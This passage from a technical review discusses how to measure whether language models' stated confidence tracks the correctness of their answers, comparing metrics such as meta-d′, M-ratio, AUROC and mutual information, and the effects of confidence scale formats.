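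Meta-d′ instead assumes bell curves in the original task. It was designed for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Measure how well the model does the task. The ordinary, type-1 d′ is z(share of positive sentences the model labels positive) − z(share of negative sentences it labels positive).
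2. Imagine an ideal observer whose confidence uses the same evidence as its answer, so that it is surer the further the evidence lies from the line dividing the two answers. For a given d′ and dividing line, the theory fixes every pair of type-2 hit and false-alarm rates this observer could produce.
3. Find the d′ at which the ideal observer would produce the hit and false-alarm rates actually observed. This value is meta-d′.
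4. Divide meta-d′ by d′. The result, called the M-ratio, is 1 if the confidence reports use all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 if they use 70% of it.

Fleming and Lau point out that a single cut is enough to identify the ideal observer's curve, because the curves for different values of d′ never overlap. Researchers can therefore calculate meta-d′ from a two-valued report, but only if they assume that the underlying distributions are equally wide. Columbia University's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* recommends assuming equal widths unless researchers can measure the widths without using confidence ratings, for example by changing the payoffs for each answer.

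The method also assumes that the questions are about equally difficult, which is rarely true of exams given to language models. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example had two options each and the model favoured neither option. Its accuracy of 70% would correspond to a d′ of 1.05, but its confidence reports would give a meta-d′ of about 2.8. The M-ratio would be about 2.7, as if the confidence reports drew on far more information than the answers did.

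Servajean and Servajean note that a ratio above 1 can arise when a reporter gathers more information between answering and rating. Questions of mixed difficulty can also produce such a ratio, without any extra information. A model might know 400 answers and guess the other 600, getting half the guesses right by luck. If it reported 100 on the answers it knew and 0 on its guesses, its false-alarm rate would be zero and its meta-d′ infinite.

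Servajean and Servajean used the measure on two-choice tasks, the kind it was made for. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium each judged at least 10,000 sentences in three of these tasks, one of which was spotting whether someone had deleted a "the". The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90. On the film-review task, the models used the whole five-point confidence scale. On the other two, Mistral used essentially only two of the points. Its M-ratio on both tasks was lower than GPT-5's, though the researchers considered the differences inconclusive in practical terms, and it was not significantly lower than DeepSeek's.

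Their results also show why correcting for performance is useful. Across models and tasks, AUROC correlated with d′ at 0.9, so a higher AUROC often just meant an easier task. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly from task to task, while its M-ratio did not. In one comparison between two models on different tasks, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders.

Most questions put to language models are not two-choice tasks, however. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people and notes that most of them apply only to tasks with two choices. A free answer to a trivia question has no second alternative from which to compute d′. A researcher can substitute right and wrong for the two alternatives, but as Cacioli explains, d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table, so the M-ratio is close to 1 by construction.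 In Cacioli's data, the small remaining differences in M-ratio between models almost exactly followed the ratio of the curve widths.

The formula Dai and Wang give for meta-d′ is Fleming and Lau's type-2 d′, z(H) − z(F), rather than this procedure. They applied it to exam questions with four options and to maths problems with free answers. They counted confidence above 90 as high, then repeated the analysis with a cut at 95. GPT-5.2 reported exactly 95 on 42% of the questions, so those answers moved from high to low in the second analysis. Dai and Wang's M-ratios, which range from 0.62 to 0.92 on the 0-to-100 scale, are therefore not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean.

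For open questions, Cacioli recommends measuring how much the report reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio doesn't require bell curves or a second alternative. It is 0 for any constant report and 0.18 in the worked example, so knowing whether the report was 0 or 100 removes 18% of the uncertainty. Cacioli's four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions, with confidence taken from token probabilities. Random variation raises the estimate in small samples, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence figures among the answers, recalculates the estimate, and subtracts the result from the original.

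### Empty cells

Measures that use z fail if a model gives the same report for every right answer or for every wrong one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens with perfect reporters and with saturated ones, such as the two small models that never reported confidence below 50.

The usual remedy is to alter the counts slightly. Hautus (1995) compared two ways to do this. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to every cell of the table, whether or not any cell is empty. The other rule changes only proportions of exactly 0 or 1, moving each inwards by 1/(2N), where N is the number of answers behind it. Brown and White found that adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to all the counts worked best overall when collecting more data was impossible. Researchers should choose a rule in advance, but they don't always. *Knowing that you know that you know?*, an experiment with human participants, added 0.5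 to each cell at the analysis stage because its registered plan hadn't covered the problem.

The log-linear rule barely affects the worked example, where type-2 d′ falls from 1.47 to 1.46, but it matters much more at the extremes. A perfect reporter gets a d′ of 6.1 with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, but 4.6 with 70 and 30, so the figure mostly reflects the number of questions. A model that always reports 100 on the original 1,000 questions gets 0.25 instead of zero, only because it has more right answers than wrong ones and the added halves therefore lower its hit rate less than its false-alarm rate. Dai and Wang added 0.5 to every cell, so a small positive d′ like this from a heavily saturated model would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The AUROC needs no such correction and is exactly 0.5 for any constant report.

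### Cacioli's validity screen

All seven small models failed an early version of the validity screen. Cacioli (2026) replaced it in November with a corrected version, in *Screen Before You Interpret*. The corrected screen's indices take their names from clinical questionnaires and are all calculated from the two-by-two table.

| Index | Meaning | Formula | In the example | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
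| L | Share of wrong answers with high confidence | b / (b + d) | 0.50 | 0.95 or more |
| Fp | Share of right answers with low confidence | c / (a + c) | 0.071 | 0.50 or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers with low confidence | Fp − (1 − L) | −0.429 | Above 0 |
| TRIN | Share of the more common report | max(a + b, c + d) / N | 0.80 | 0.95 or more (warning only) |
| r | Correlation between report and correctness | ordinary correlation of 0s and 1s | 0.49 | None |

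L is the false-alarm rate F, and Fp is 1 minus the hit rate H. RBS is therefore F − H, and the AUROC of a two-valued report equals (1 − RBS)/2. A high L means the model is confident about nearly everything it gets wrong, while a high Fp means it doubts most of what it gets right. A positive RBS means the model is confident more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

A model is Invalid only if an index passes its cut-off and the index's 95% confidence interval meets a further requirement. The lower end of the interval must be above 0.90 for L or above 0.40 for Fp, and the interval for RBS must exclude zero. If the index passes the cut-off but the interval doesn't meet the requirement, the verdict is Indeterminate. To be Valid, a model must trigger none of the cut-offs and have an RBS interval entirely below zero. In the worked example, the RBS interval runs from −0.49 to −0.37, so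 the model is Valid.

Cacioli added the requirement about the RBS interval after simulating a reporter that gives high confidence to a random 80% of its answers. The previous version of the screen classified this reporter as Valid in about half of runs, and the new version does so in 2 or 3%.

Because of the intervals, the screen needs a lot of data. It can classify a model as Invalid on L only if the model has given at least 35 wrong answers, even when all of them were given with high confidence. If L is exactly 0.95, the screen needs 139 wrong answers. A model that gets 95% of its answers right would have to answer about 2,800 questions to produce that many.

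For graded reports, the verdict also depends on where the researcher divides low confidence from high. With a cut at 50, 24 of the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas were Invalid, because nearly all their reports were above it. With cuts between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. A model that reports only 0 and 100 has the same table, and so the same verdict, at any cut between them.

A Valid verdict means only that the reports track correctness to some detectable extent. Gemma 3 12B was rated Valid with a cut at 95, but its original reports had an AUROC of 0.505, which is useless in practice.

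An Invalid verdict doesn't always mean that a model lacks self-knowledge, either. Suppose the model in the example reported 100 on only 280 of its 700 right answers and on none of its wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.70, nearly the same as before, and a user could trust every 100 completely. But its Fp would be 0.60, so it would be Invalid. Cacioli's reason for the cut-off is practical, since a user who kept only the high-confidence answers would throw away most of the right ones. That is a sound objection only to using the reports as a filter.

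Cacioli earlier defended the screen by showing that models with better verdicts also had higher AUROCs, and the study of the seven small models cited this result. The November paper withdraws the argument as close to circular. The verdicts and AUROCs came from the same answers and largely the same reports, and for a two-valued report, RBS and AUROC are the same quantity on different scales.

### The rule against two-valued reports

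In the early screen, Cacioli required at least three distinct values before computing any index. The worked example would have failed this requirement, although its two groups of answers differ in accuracy by 56 percentage points. The steps listed in the November version don't include this rule, and Cacioli now applies the screen mainly to two-valued decisions about whether to keep an answer.

The early 95% limit on reports in the same category could also fail accurate models. If a model gets 970 of 1,000 answers right and reports 0 on exactly the 30 it gets wrong, 97% of its reports are high, and it fails despite perfect self-knowledge. In the November version, exceeding the limit produces only a warning, and five of the eight models that triggered it in Cacioli's main test were classified as Valid.

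A similar rule kept Ghosh and colleagues from making a planned comparison between the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the version trained to follow instructions. Their registered plan excluded any set of confidence reports with fewer than three distinct values. The base model used essentially only CERTAIN and NO_IDEA, so the rule removed its labels on all six groups of questions. The software could read at least 99% of the model's replies, so formatting didn't cause the exclusion.

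Two-valued reports call for some caution because they leave most pairs of answers tied, which makes rank correlations with other measures hard to interpret, and they provide only one point on the ROC curve. But counting distinct values is a poor way to detect reports that carry no information. A model that reports 100 on 998 answers, 99 on one and 98 on another passes a check for more than two values, although its reports are almost constant. Comparing the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, with an interval around the difference, tests for information directly and works equally well with two values.

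## What is lost when confidence has only two values

Even when a two-valued report is clearly informative, it doesn't show how much more the model could have reported with more values. The table of 1,000 answers in the previous section depends both on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and on how confident it must be to report "sure". Models with very different degrees of self-knowledge can therefore produce the same table.

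### Two models with the same table

In that table, the model reported a confidence of 100 on 800 answers, of which 650 were right, and 0 on another 200, of which 50 were right. Two models, B and C, would both fit this table.

| Answers | Report | Right in model B | Right in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 100 | 390 (97.5%) | 325 (81.25%) |
| Next 400 | 100 | 260 (65%) | 325 (81.25%) |
| Last 200 | 0 | 50 (25%) | 50 (25%) |

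Suppose model B has an internal signal that separates its first 400 answers from the next 400, but reports 100 on all 800. Model C also reports 100 on 800 answers, but has no internal signal of which are more reliable. Every score in the previous section is the same for both models.

A graded report would show the difference between B and C. If B used three values, one for each group, the right answer would score higher in 54,600 of the pairs that had tied at 100, and the wrong answer would score higher in only 2,600. B's AUROC would rise from 0.714 to 0.838, while C's would stay at 0.714 because C has no finer distinctions to report.

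A model more extreme than B could also fit the table. Within the group marked 100, it could rank all 650 right answers above the 150 wrong ones, and it could do the same within the group marked 0. It would then misrank only the 7,500 pairs in which the right answer got a 0 and the wrong one got a 100, so its graded AUROC would be 0.964. The same table therefore fits any graded AUROC from 0.714 to 0.964, even if we assume that any finer distinctions the model makes favor right answers over wrong ones.

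Relabelling every 100 as 81.25, as in the previous section, makes the number correct on average for both models, but it is too low for B's first 400 answers and too high for the next 400. Statisticians call the resulting increase in error grouping loss. It adds 0.021 to B's Brier score, which is 0.159 with two confidence values and would be 0.138 with three well-chosen ones. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) developed a way to estimate grouping loss and found it in modern neural networks for images and text, especially on data unlike their training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the idea to models that generate text, whose confidence can be right on average but far from the true odds on certain types of question.

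Grouping loss alone isn't evidence of hidden self-knowledge. An outsider might find that a model's confident answers about geography are more reliable than its confident answers about law, even if nothing in the model tracks the difference. To show that a model resembles B, a researcher needs a second, finer signal from the model itself.

### Moving the cut

Moving the cutoff between 0 and 100 also changes a model's scores, even if its knowledge stays the same. Suppose B raises its cutoff and reports 100 only on its best 400 answers. It then reports 0 on the other 600, of which 310 are right.

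| Score | B reports 100 on 800 answers | B reports 100 on 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 hit rate | 0.929 | 0.557 |
| Type-2 false-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| AUROC | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| Type-2 d′ | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The cautious version of B appears to have better self-knowledge when measured by AUROC and type-2 d′, but worse when measured by ECE. Both conclusions are wrong, because B can separate the same three groups of answers in both cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses type-2 d′, so training could change a model's score there merely by changing how readily the model answers yes.

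Fleming and Lau describe an extreme case in which a person rates every answer as low confidence out of shyness or humility. These reports carry no information, even if the person can judge which answers are right. A saturated model could have a cut so low that nearly every answer passes it, or its confidence could be unrelated to whether its answers are right. The table looks the same in both cases. Fleming and Lau recommend the area under the ROC curve partly because it shouldn't depend on a general tendency towards high confidence. That works with several ratings, but with only two, the area changes when the cut moves.

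With graded reports, a researcher can try a cutoff at each confidence level and measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, independently of how high it is overall. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, did this with three small open models on factual questions, using the average log-probability of each answer's text instead of stated confidence. Mistral 7B had a worse calibration error than the chat version of Llama 3 8B (0.112 against 0.089) but scored higher on separating right answers from wrong ones (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concluded that Mistral was better at telling the two apart and needed only a different cutoff.

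The principle is sound, but this example is weak. When Cacioli grouped the answers differently, Mistral's separation score fell to between 1.45 and 1.59. Llama leads 0.773 to 0.713 on the ordinary area under the curve, which doesn't assume bell curves.

Psychologists can move a person's cut by changing the payoffs, without changing the person's underlying ability. Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does the same for models, and found that it doesn't. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the cut, but it also raised the area under the curve by 0.071 to 0.146 and made the models less accurate. The base version of Llama 3 fell from 59.2% right to 33.6%. Temperature changes the models' answers, so the confidence reports at the two settings are about different answers.

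### Merging values cannot add information

A user can turn B's graded report into its two-valued report by merging the top two groups, so the graded report contains all the information in the two-valued one. The user can't undo the merge, because the two-valued report doesn't record which group an answer came from. Merging loses information about accuracy if the merged groups differ in accuracy, as in B, but not if they are equally accurate, as in C.

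The mutual information from the previous section, measured here in bits, puts a number on the loss. Before seeing any report, a user knows only that 70% of the answers are right. For an answer with probability p of being right, the uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. For p = 0.70 it is 0.88. After a report of 100, the chance that the answer is right is 81.25% and the uncertainty is 0.70 bits. After a report of 0, it is 0.81 bits. The information in the report is the average drop:

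0.881 − (0.8 × 0.696 + 0.2 × 0.811) = 0.162 bits

The two-valued report therefore carries about 0.16 of the 0.88 bits for both B and C. With three values, B's report would carry 0.28 bits and C's would still carry 0.16. Where the cut falls matters here too, since the cautious version of B carries 0.21 bits with only two values.

Merging confidence levels can give a model a better (lower) Brier score even though the merged report contains less information. This can happen when the model's finer numbers are badly wrong and one sensible number replaces them.

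Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed this quantity as a measure of how well people judge their own decisions, partly because the M-ratio, described in the previous section, does not directly reward finer reports. Someone who can tell answers that are 80% to 85% reliable from answers that are 85% to 90% reliable seems to know more than someone who lumps them together, but the M-ratio may not reflect the difference. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, makes the same criticism and also points out that information measures ignore direction, so a model that was confident only when it was wrong would score as well as one that was confident only when it was right.

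Dayan applied the measure to an existing experiment in which 20 people saw a striped pattern for a tenth of a second, judged whether it tilted left or right, and gave their confidence on a nearly continuous scale. In the easiest condition, one person got 855 of 998 trials right. When the scale was split in two at the most informative point, this person's confident judgements were right 415 times out of 420. The two-valued reports removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a judgement was right, or 16%, which is close to the 18% in the worked example.

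When Dayan divided people's reports into more levels, from two up to ten, the information increased and then levelled off. The gain was largest in the hardest condition. People could grade their confidence more finely than "sure" or "not sure", but not nearly as finely as the scale's roughly 500 values allowed.

The information depended on the position of the cuts as well as their number. In one of Dayan's simulations with four levels, spacing the levels evenly raised the information from 0.10 to 0.12 bits, while in another it lowered the information from 0.62 to 0.60 bits.

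### Accepting some answers and checking the rest

The loss matters in practice to anyone who wants to accept a model's most confident answers and have a person check the others. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage in exchange for lower risk.

With the two-valued report, a user can accept the 800 answers marked 100, for a coverage of 80% and a risk of 18.75%, or accept everything, for a risk of 30%. Being stricter would mean accepting a random part of the 800, which wouldn't lower the risk, so a user who can tolerate at most 5% risk can't accept any group of answers. With B's graded report, they could accept 400 answers at a risk of 2.5%. C couldn't offer them such a group, however many values it used.

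When confidence reports use only a few values, the graph of risk against coverage has steps. Lowering the threshold doesn't change which answers are accepted until it reaches the next value in use, and then all the answers with that value are added at once.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted how many distinct confidence levels language models use. They gave nine models three tests in which each item had two possible answers: questions about a passage, biomedical questions, and pairs of sentences where the model had to judge whether the second followed from the first. They excluded two of the 27 combinations of model and test because the replies were unreadable, leaving 25.

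Stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct acceptance levels, with a median of 6. In the median case, 58% of the answers shared a single level. GPT-4o-mini had only two levels on the sentence pairs, so its graph had two steps.

Models also give coarse confidence scores in translation. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two open models rated their confidence in their own translations on a free numeric scale from 0 to 1. They gave only multiples of 0.1, so they used at most 11 values, compared with six for a scale of fixed labels.

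Sun and colleagues also built finer scores by querying the model ten times about each case and combining the replies with weights learned from marked examples. In one version the ten queries were sub-questions, such as whether a passage explicitly supports an answer. After calibration, the scores had a median of 228 levels and a maximum of 282, and the largest group of cases sharing a score typically made up only 3% of the total.

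Their main conclusion is that stated confidence ranks cases well but is too coarse to control. The claim about coarseness is convincing, but the ranking result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because they measured how well the score separated cases whose true label was "yes" from those whose true label was "no". A model that answers accurately will do well on that measure even if its confidence never varies.

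The ranking measure also gave inflated results for confidence scores that carried no information. GPT-5-nano had a single confidence level on all three tests, and its accuracy of 62% to 66% is what it would have got by giving the same answer every time. It still scored between 0.81 and 0.83, about halfway from chance to perfect. The software probably joined the ends of the curve with a straight line, which would make the score the average of 1 and the model's accuracy. On one test its accuracy was 0.623, which gives an average of 0.812, exactly its score there.

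Comparisons based on right and wrong answers are more relevant here, and they don't show a general advantage for the finer scores. Across the whole range of thresholds, stated confidence had the better trade-off between risk and coverage in 12 of the 25 cases, and the combined sub-question score did in 10. The combined score tended to help weak models and hurt strong ones. Its hundreds of levels gave finer control over how many answers to accept, but it often ranked the answers less well.

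More digits alone don't help, and a report with 200 values can contain less information than one with five. When Sun and colleagues asked models for confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six cases. GPT-4o-mini's score on the biomedical questions fell from 0.936 to 0.580. Adding random noise to the stated numbers also creates more levels, but it left coverage unchanged in 17 of 18 cases.

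Sometimes, though, the scores contain finer information that a coarse set of thresholds misses. Token probabilities were available for two of the models, and between 65% and 94% of the resulting confidence scores were above 0.99. Sun and colleagues chose among 200 evenly spaced thresholds, which could hardly separate scores so close together. When they spread the scores out without changing their order, the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could handle at a risk of 5% rose from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. Spreading the scores added no information, so a user who could set exact thresholds would have had the same coverage without it.

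### The cost of rounding in human forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy people's forecasts lose when they are rounded, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made about 380 political questions. They changed every forecast below 50% to 25% and every forecast above 50% to 75%, then recalculated the Brier scores. On average the scores got 31% worse, compared with 12% for three levels and about 2% for seven equal ones. The average loss was 15% for untrained people working alone and 562% for the top 2% of forecasters, though the median loss in that top group was 142%. Some of the top group's loss comes from the replacement numbers, because a forecast of 75% can't score better than 0.0625 and the group's median score was 0.032. But the findings held when they replaced forecasts with the average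 in each range instead of the midpoint. The volunteers were forecasting events, not rating their own answers, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but the result does show that a two-value scale loses the most when the person reporting has the most information to convey.

### When two values are enough

A two-valued report loses nothing if the model's own knowledge has only two levels, as with C or a model that either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Models may be closer to this than people are, since their repeated answers to a question are often all right or all wrong. Ghosh and colleagues describe the agreement among ten sampled answers as coarse and "often polarized", but it had twice the resolution of stated confidence. A signal that is mostly near its extremes can be more informative if it is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

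In Dayan's simulations, extra confidence levels never reduced the information, but they added very little when the simulated rater had nearly perfect evidence about whether the decision was right.

Some evidence suggests that human confidence comes in only a few levels. In *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete*, Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo (2016) had nine people make two linked judgements about whether a signal was above or below a reference value. The second signal came from the upper part of the range if the first judgement was right and from the lower part if it was wrong, so people could use their confidence in the first judgement to make the second. A model with two or three levels of confidence predicted their choices better than one that used the full probabilities. The study is far from settling the question, because it had only nine participants and tested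 only one rival model. Its result also fits poorly with Dayan's finding that further levels made people's reports more informative.

Two values can also be enough for a model with finer knowledge, if the user only has to decide whether to accept an answer or recheck it. In the theory of persuasion, one party chooses what to signal and another chooses how to act. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) proves that when two signals lead to the same action, a single recommendation of that action can replace them. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) states the general result that the best signaling scheme never needs more signals than there are actions.

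But the cutoff has to suit that user. Suppose rechecking an answer means a loss of 1 unit and always catches a mistake, while accepting a wrong answer means a larger loss. The user then picks the action with the smaller expected loss for each group of model B's answers.

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Total cost with B's two values | Total cost with B's three values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 |
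| 4 | 800 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 700 |

When a mistake costs 2, the user accepts the same 800 answers with the binary report as with the graded one, so nothing is lost. When a mistake costs 4, the user would like to recheck the group that is 65% reliable but can't tell from the binary report which answers are in it. When a mistake costs 10, the answers marked 100 are too risky to accept as a whole, so a user with the binary report rechecks all 1,000, including the 400 that are almost always right.

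B could fix this by moving its cut so that it reports 100 only on its best 400 answers. The total loss would then be 640 or 700 for the users who lose more from a mistake, the same as with three values. But it would rise from 500 to 600 for the user who loses 2 per mistake, so no single cut suits everyone. Two values are enough only if the model has information about how much a mistake loses the person it is answering. If it does adjust its cut to each user, the share of answers it reports at 100 will change with that loss, although its self-knowledge stays the same.

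## Graded formats: number ranges, labels and probabilities over several answers

If no single cutoff suits every user, the model can be asked for a finer confidence report so that each user can choose their own. Researchers have tried whole numbers on different ranges, labels from an ordered list, probabilities for several answers at once, and several estimates of the same probability. Any of these formats can make reports more varied, but as the previous section showed, more varied reports aren't always more informative.

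### Whole numbers on different ranges

Dai and Wang tested whether 0 to 100 is a good range by changing its end points while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Each model answered a question and then followed an instruction such as "rate your confidence as an integer between 0 and 20". They converted every report to a scale from 0 to 1, so 15 out of 20 became 0.75. They also added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, to the six described earlier.

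Their main measure was the M-ratio, which should show how much of the evidence behind the answers the confidence reports use.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
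| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Every model had its highest ratio on the 0-to-20 scale and its lowest on the 0-to-5 scale. The six main models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales. On exam questions, GPT-5.2's gain of 0.03 remained when the researchers made its choice of words more random, asked it to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, or reversed the scale so that a low number meant certainty.

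Reports were also more varied on the shorter scale, although it has only a fifth as many values. On the exam questions, GPT-5.2's reports had an entropy of 2.85 bits on the 0-to-20 scale, roughly equivalent to an even spread over seven values. On the 0-to-100 scale, the entropy was 1.48 bits, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than three. Multiples of five made up 61% of its reports on the shorter scale and 94% on the longer one.

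Dai and Wang think the models' habits come from how often particular numbers appear in training text. As evidence, they looked at the probabilities Llama 4 Maverick gave to different numbers just before it chose one. Multiples of five received 92% of the probability on the 0-to-100 scale and 67% on the 0-to-20 scale. These figures confirm that the preference exists before the model writes its number, but don't show where the preference came from.

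### Is 0 to 20 really better?

The M-ratios are weaker evidence than their consistency suggests. As explained earlier, Dai and Wang's formula for meta-d′ computes the simpler type-2 d′, which divides the reports into high and low at a single cut. They used cuts at 0.9 and 0.95 on the rescaled reports, and these fall in different places on each scale.

| Scale | Counts as high with a cut at 0.9 | Counts as high with a cut at 0.95 |
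|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

Suppose a model is about 90% confident in each answer in a large group. On the 0-to-100 scale it reports 90, which counts as low with either cut. The equivalent on the 0-to-20 scale is 18, but a model that tends to report multiples of five might report 20, which counts as high with either cut. The whole group would then move from low to high, even though the model had no more information about its answers.

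A shift like this raised the type-2 d′ of the imaginary model B in the previous section from 1.47 to 1.98, while the shorter scale raised GPT-5.2's only from 1.84 to 1.92. Dai and Wang found the gains statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a shift in the cuts. Repeating the result across models and prompts does little to rule it out either, because the cuts stayed in the same places each time.

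The M-ratio's denominator, d′, has a similar problem. It should measure how well the model does the original task. But Dai and Wang define both d′ and the numerator, meta-d′, as the separation between right and wrong answers in the confidence reports, at different cutoffs. The ratio therefore compares two measures of the same reports. For Llama 4 Maverick, meta-d′ rose by about 5% on the shorter scale and the M-ratio by about 9%, which implies that d′ fell even though the model's accuracy rose slightly.

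The AUROC would allow a fairer comparison of the scales because it doesn't need a cut. In their appendices, Dai and Wang compare the scales on calibration error, which was also lowest on the 0-to-20 scale, but they give AUROCs only for the 0-to-100 scale. They don't state which cut produced the M-ratios, and they leave an analysis over all cuts to future work.

At least one of the AUROCs also conflicts with the other published figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on about two-thirds of the exam questions, including 67% of the ones it got right and 62% of the ones it got wrong. Even if its lower reports had ranked the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC on those questions could not have been much above 0.6. The same calculation for all three tests gives only a slightly higher limit, but the published average is 0.79.

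The 0-to-20 scale seems to make models use more of the available values. It is still an open question whether the scale also helps them separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Dai and Wang also kept the upper end at 100 and raised the lower end to 20, 40 or 60. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, a model halfway between no confidence and certainty should report 80. The models didn't spread their reports across the new scale. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned about 12 points on the ordinary scale but less than 3 on the 60-to-100 scale. Qwen3-30B's spanned little more than 1 point on the 60-to-100 scale.

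Starting the scale at 20 made little difference to the M-ratios, but starting it at 60 lowered them for all six models, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The cuts may also explain part of this fall. A report of 95, GPT-5.2's most common, rescales to 0.95 on the ordinary scale but to 0.875 on the 60-to-100 scale, which puts it below the cut at 0.9. The narrowing of the reports doesn't depend on any cut, so it is better evidence that the models were choosing familiar high numbers largely regardless of how the scale was defined.

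Models also favored multiples of five on scales with unusual endpoints. On scales of 0 to 73, 7 to 79 and 14 to 86, between 72% and 77% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five. On a scale of 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five, but they made up at least 58% of every model's reports.

Many replies to the 3-to-38 prompt fell outside that range. Dai and Wang counted a reply as a violation if it was outside the range by more than 5% of the range's width, which here means 1 or less, or 40 or more. The violation rate was 8.6% for GPT-5.2, 18.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. On the ordinary scale it was almost zero.

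A smaller change to the scale, from 0–100 to 0–97, lowered every model's M-ratio by 0.02. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that the number 100 has a particular influence on the models' reports. But a report of 90 is below the 0.9 cut on the first scale and above it on the second, so this result has the same weakness as the one for 0 to 20.

### Labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain"

A model that reports its confidence with labels can't favor round numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate request, the researchers showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to classify its confidence into one of ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covered a tenth of the probability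 scale. If a researcher scores each label at the middle of its range, the top label counts as 95%, so no answer is recorded as completely certain.

When Cacioli asked small models for an answer and one of ten confidence phrases in a single reply, most of them stopped answering correctly. Asking for the phrase in a separate request, after the model has answered, prevents this.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the labels with the token probabilities of the models' chosen answers, after recalibrating those probabilities on another 1,000 questions. The labels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so the labels were not just rounded versions of the probabilities. The study doesn't establish whether labels are better or worse than stated numbers, because the models didn't rate the same answers on a numeric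 scale.

### Probabilities over several answers

A model can also divide its confidence among several possible answers. When Tian and colleagues (2023) asked for up to four guesses, calibration improved much more than discrimination. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) uses a prompt that has the model reason about all the possible answers and give each one a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. On open questions, where the model can't list every answer, it can assign some of the probability to "None of the above". The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

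Asking a model to divide 100% among several answers makes a report of 100 harder to give, because each percentage point given to a rival answer has to come from the favoured one. Asking for several guesses without a fixed total doesn't have this effect. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a model gives two competing guesses whose probabilities add up to 110%.

Wang and colleagues compared the full distribution with a single stated probability and with two guesses. The table shows the results for the strongest model in their main comparison and for a small model. The multiple-choice figures are averages over three tests, and the open-question figures over two.

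| Model and questions | ECE, one figure | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution | AUROC, one figure | AUROC, two guesses | AUROC, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.681 |

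Calibration improved greatly in every row. Discrimination improved substantially for GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, though two guesses were enough for most of that gain. Discrimination improved only slightly for Qwen3-4B.

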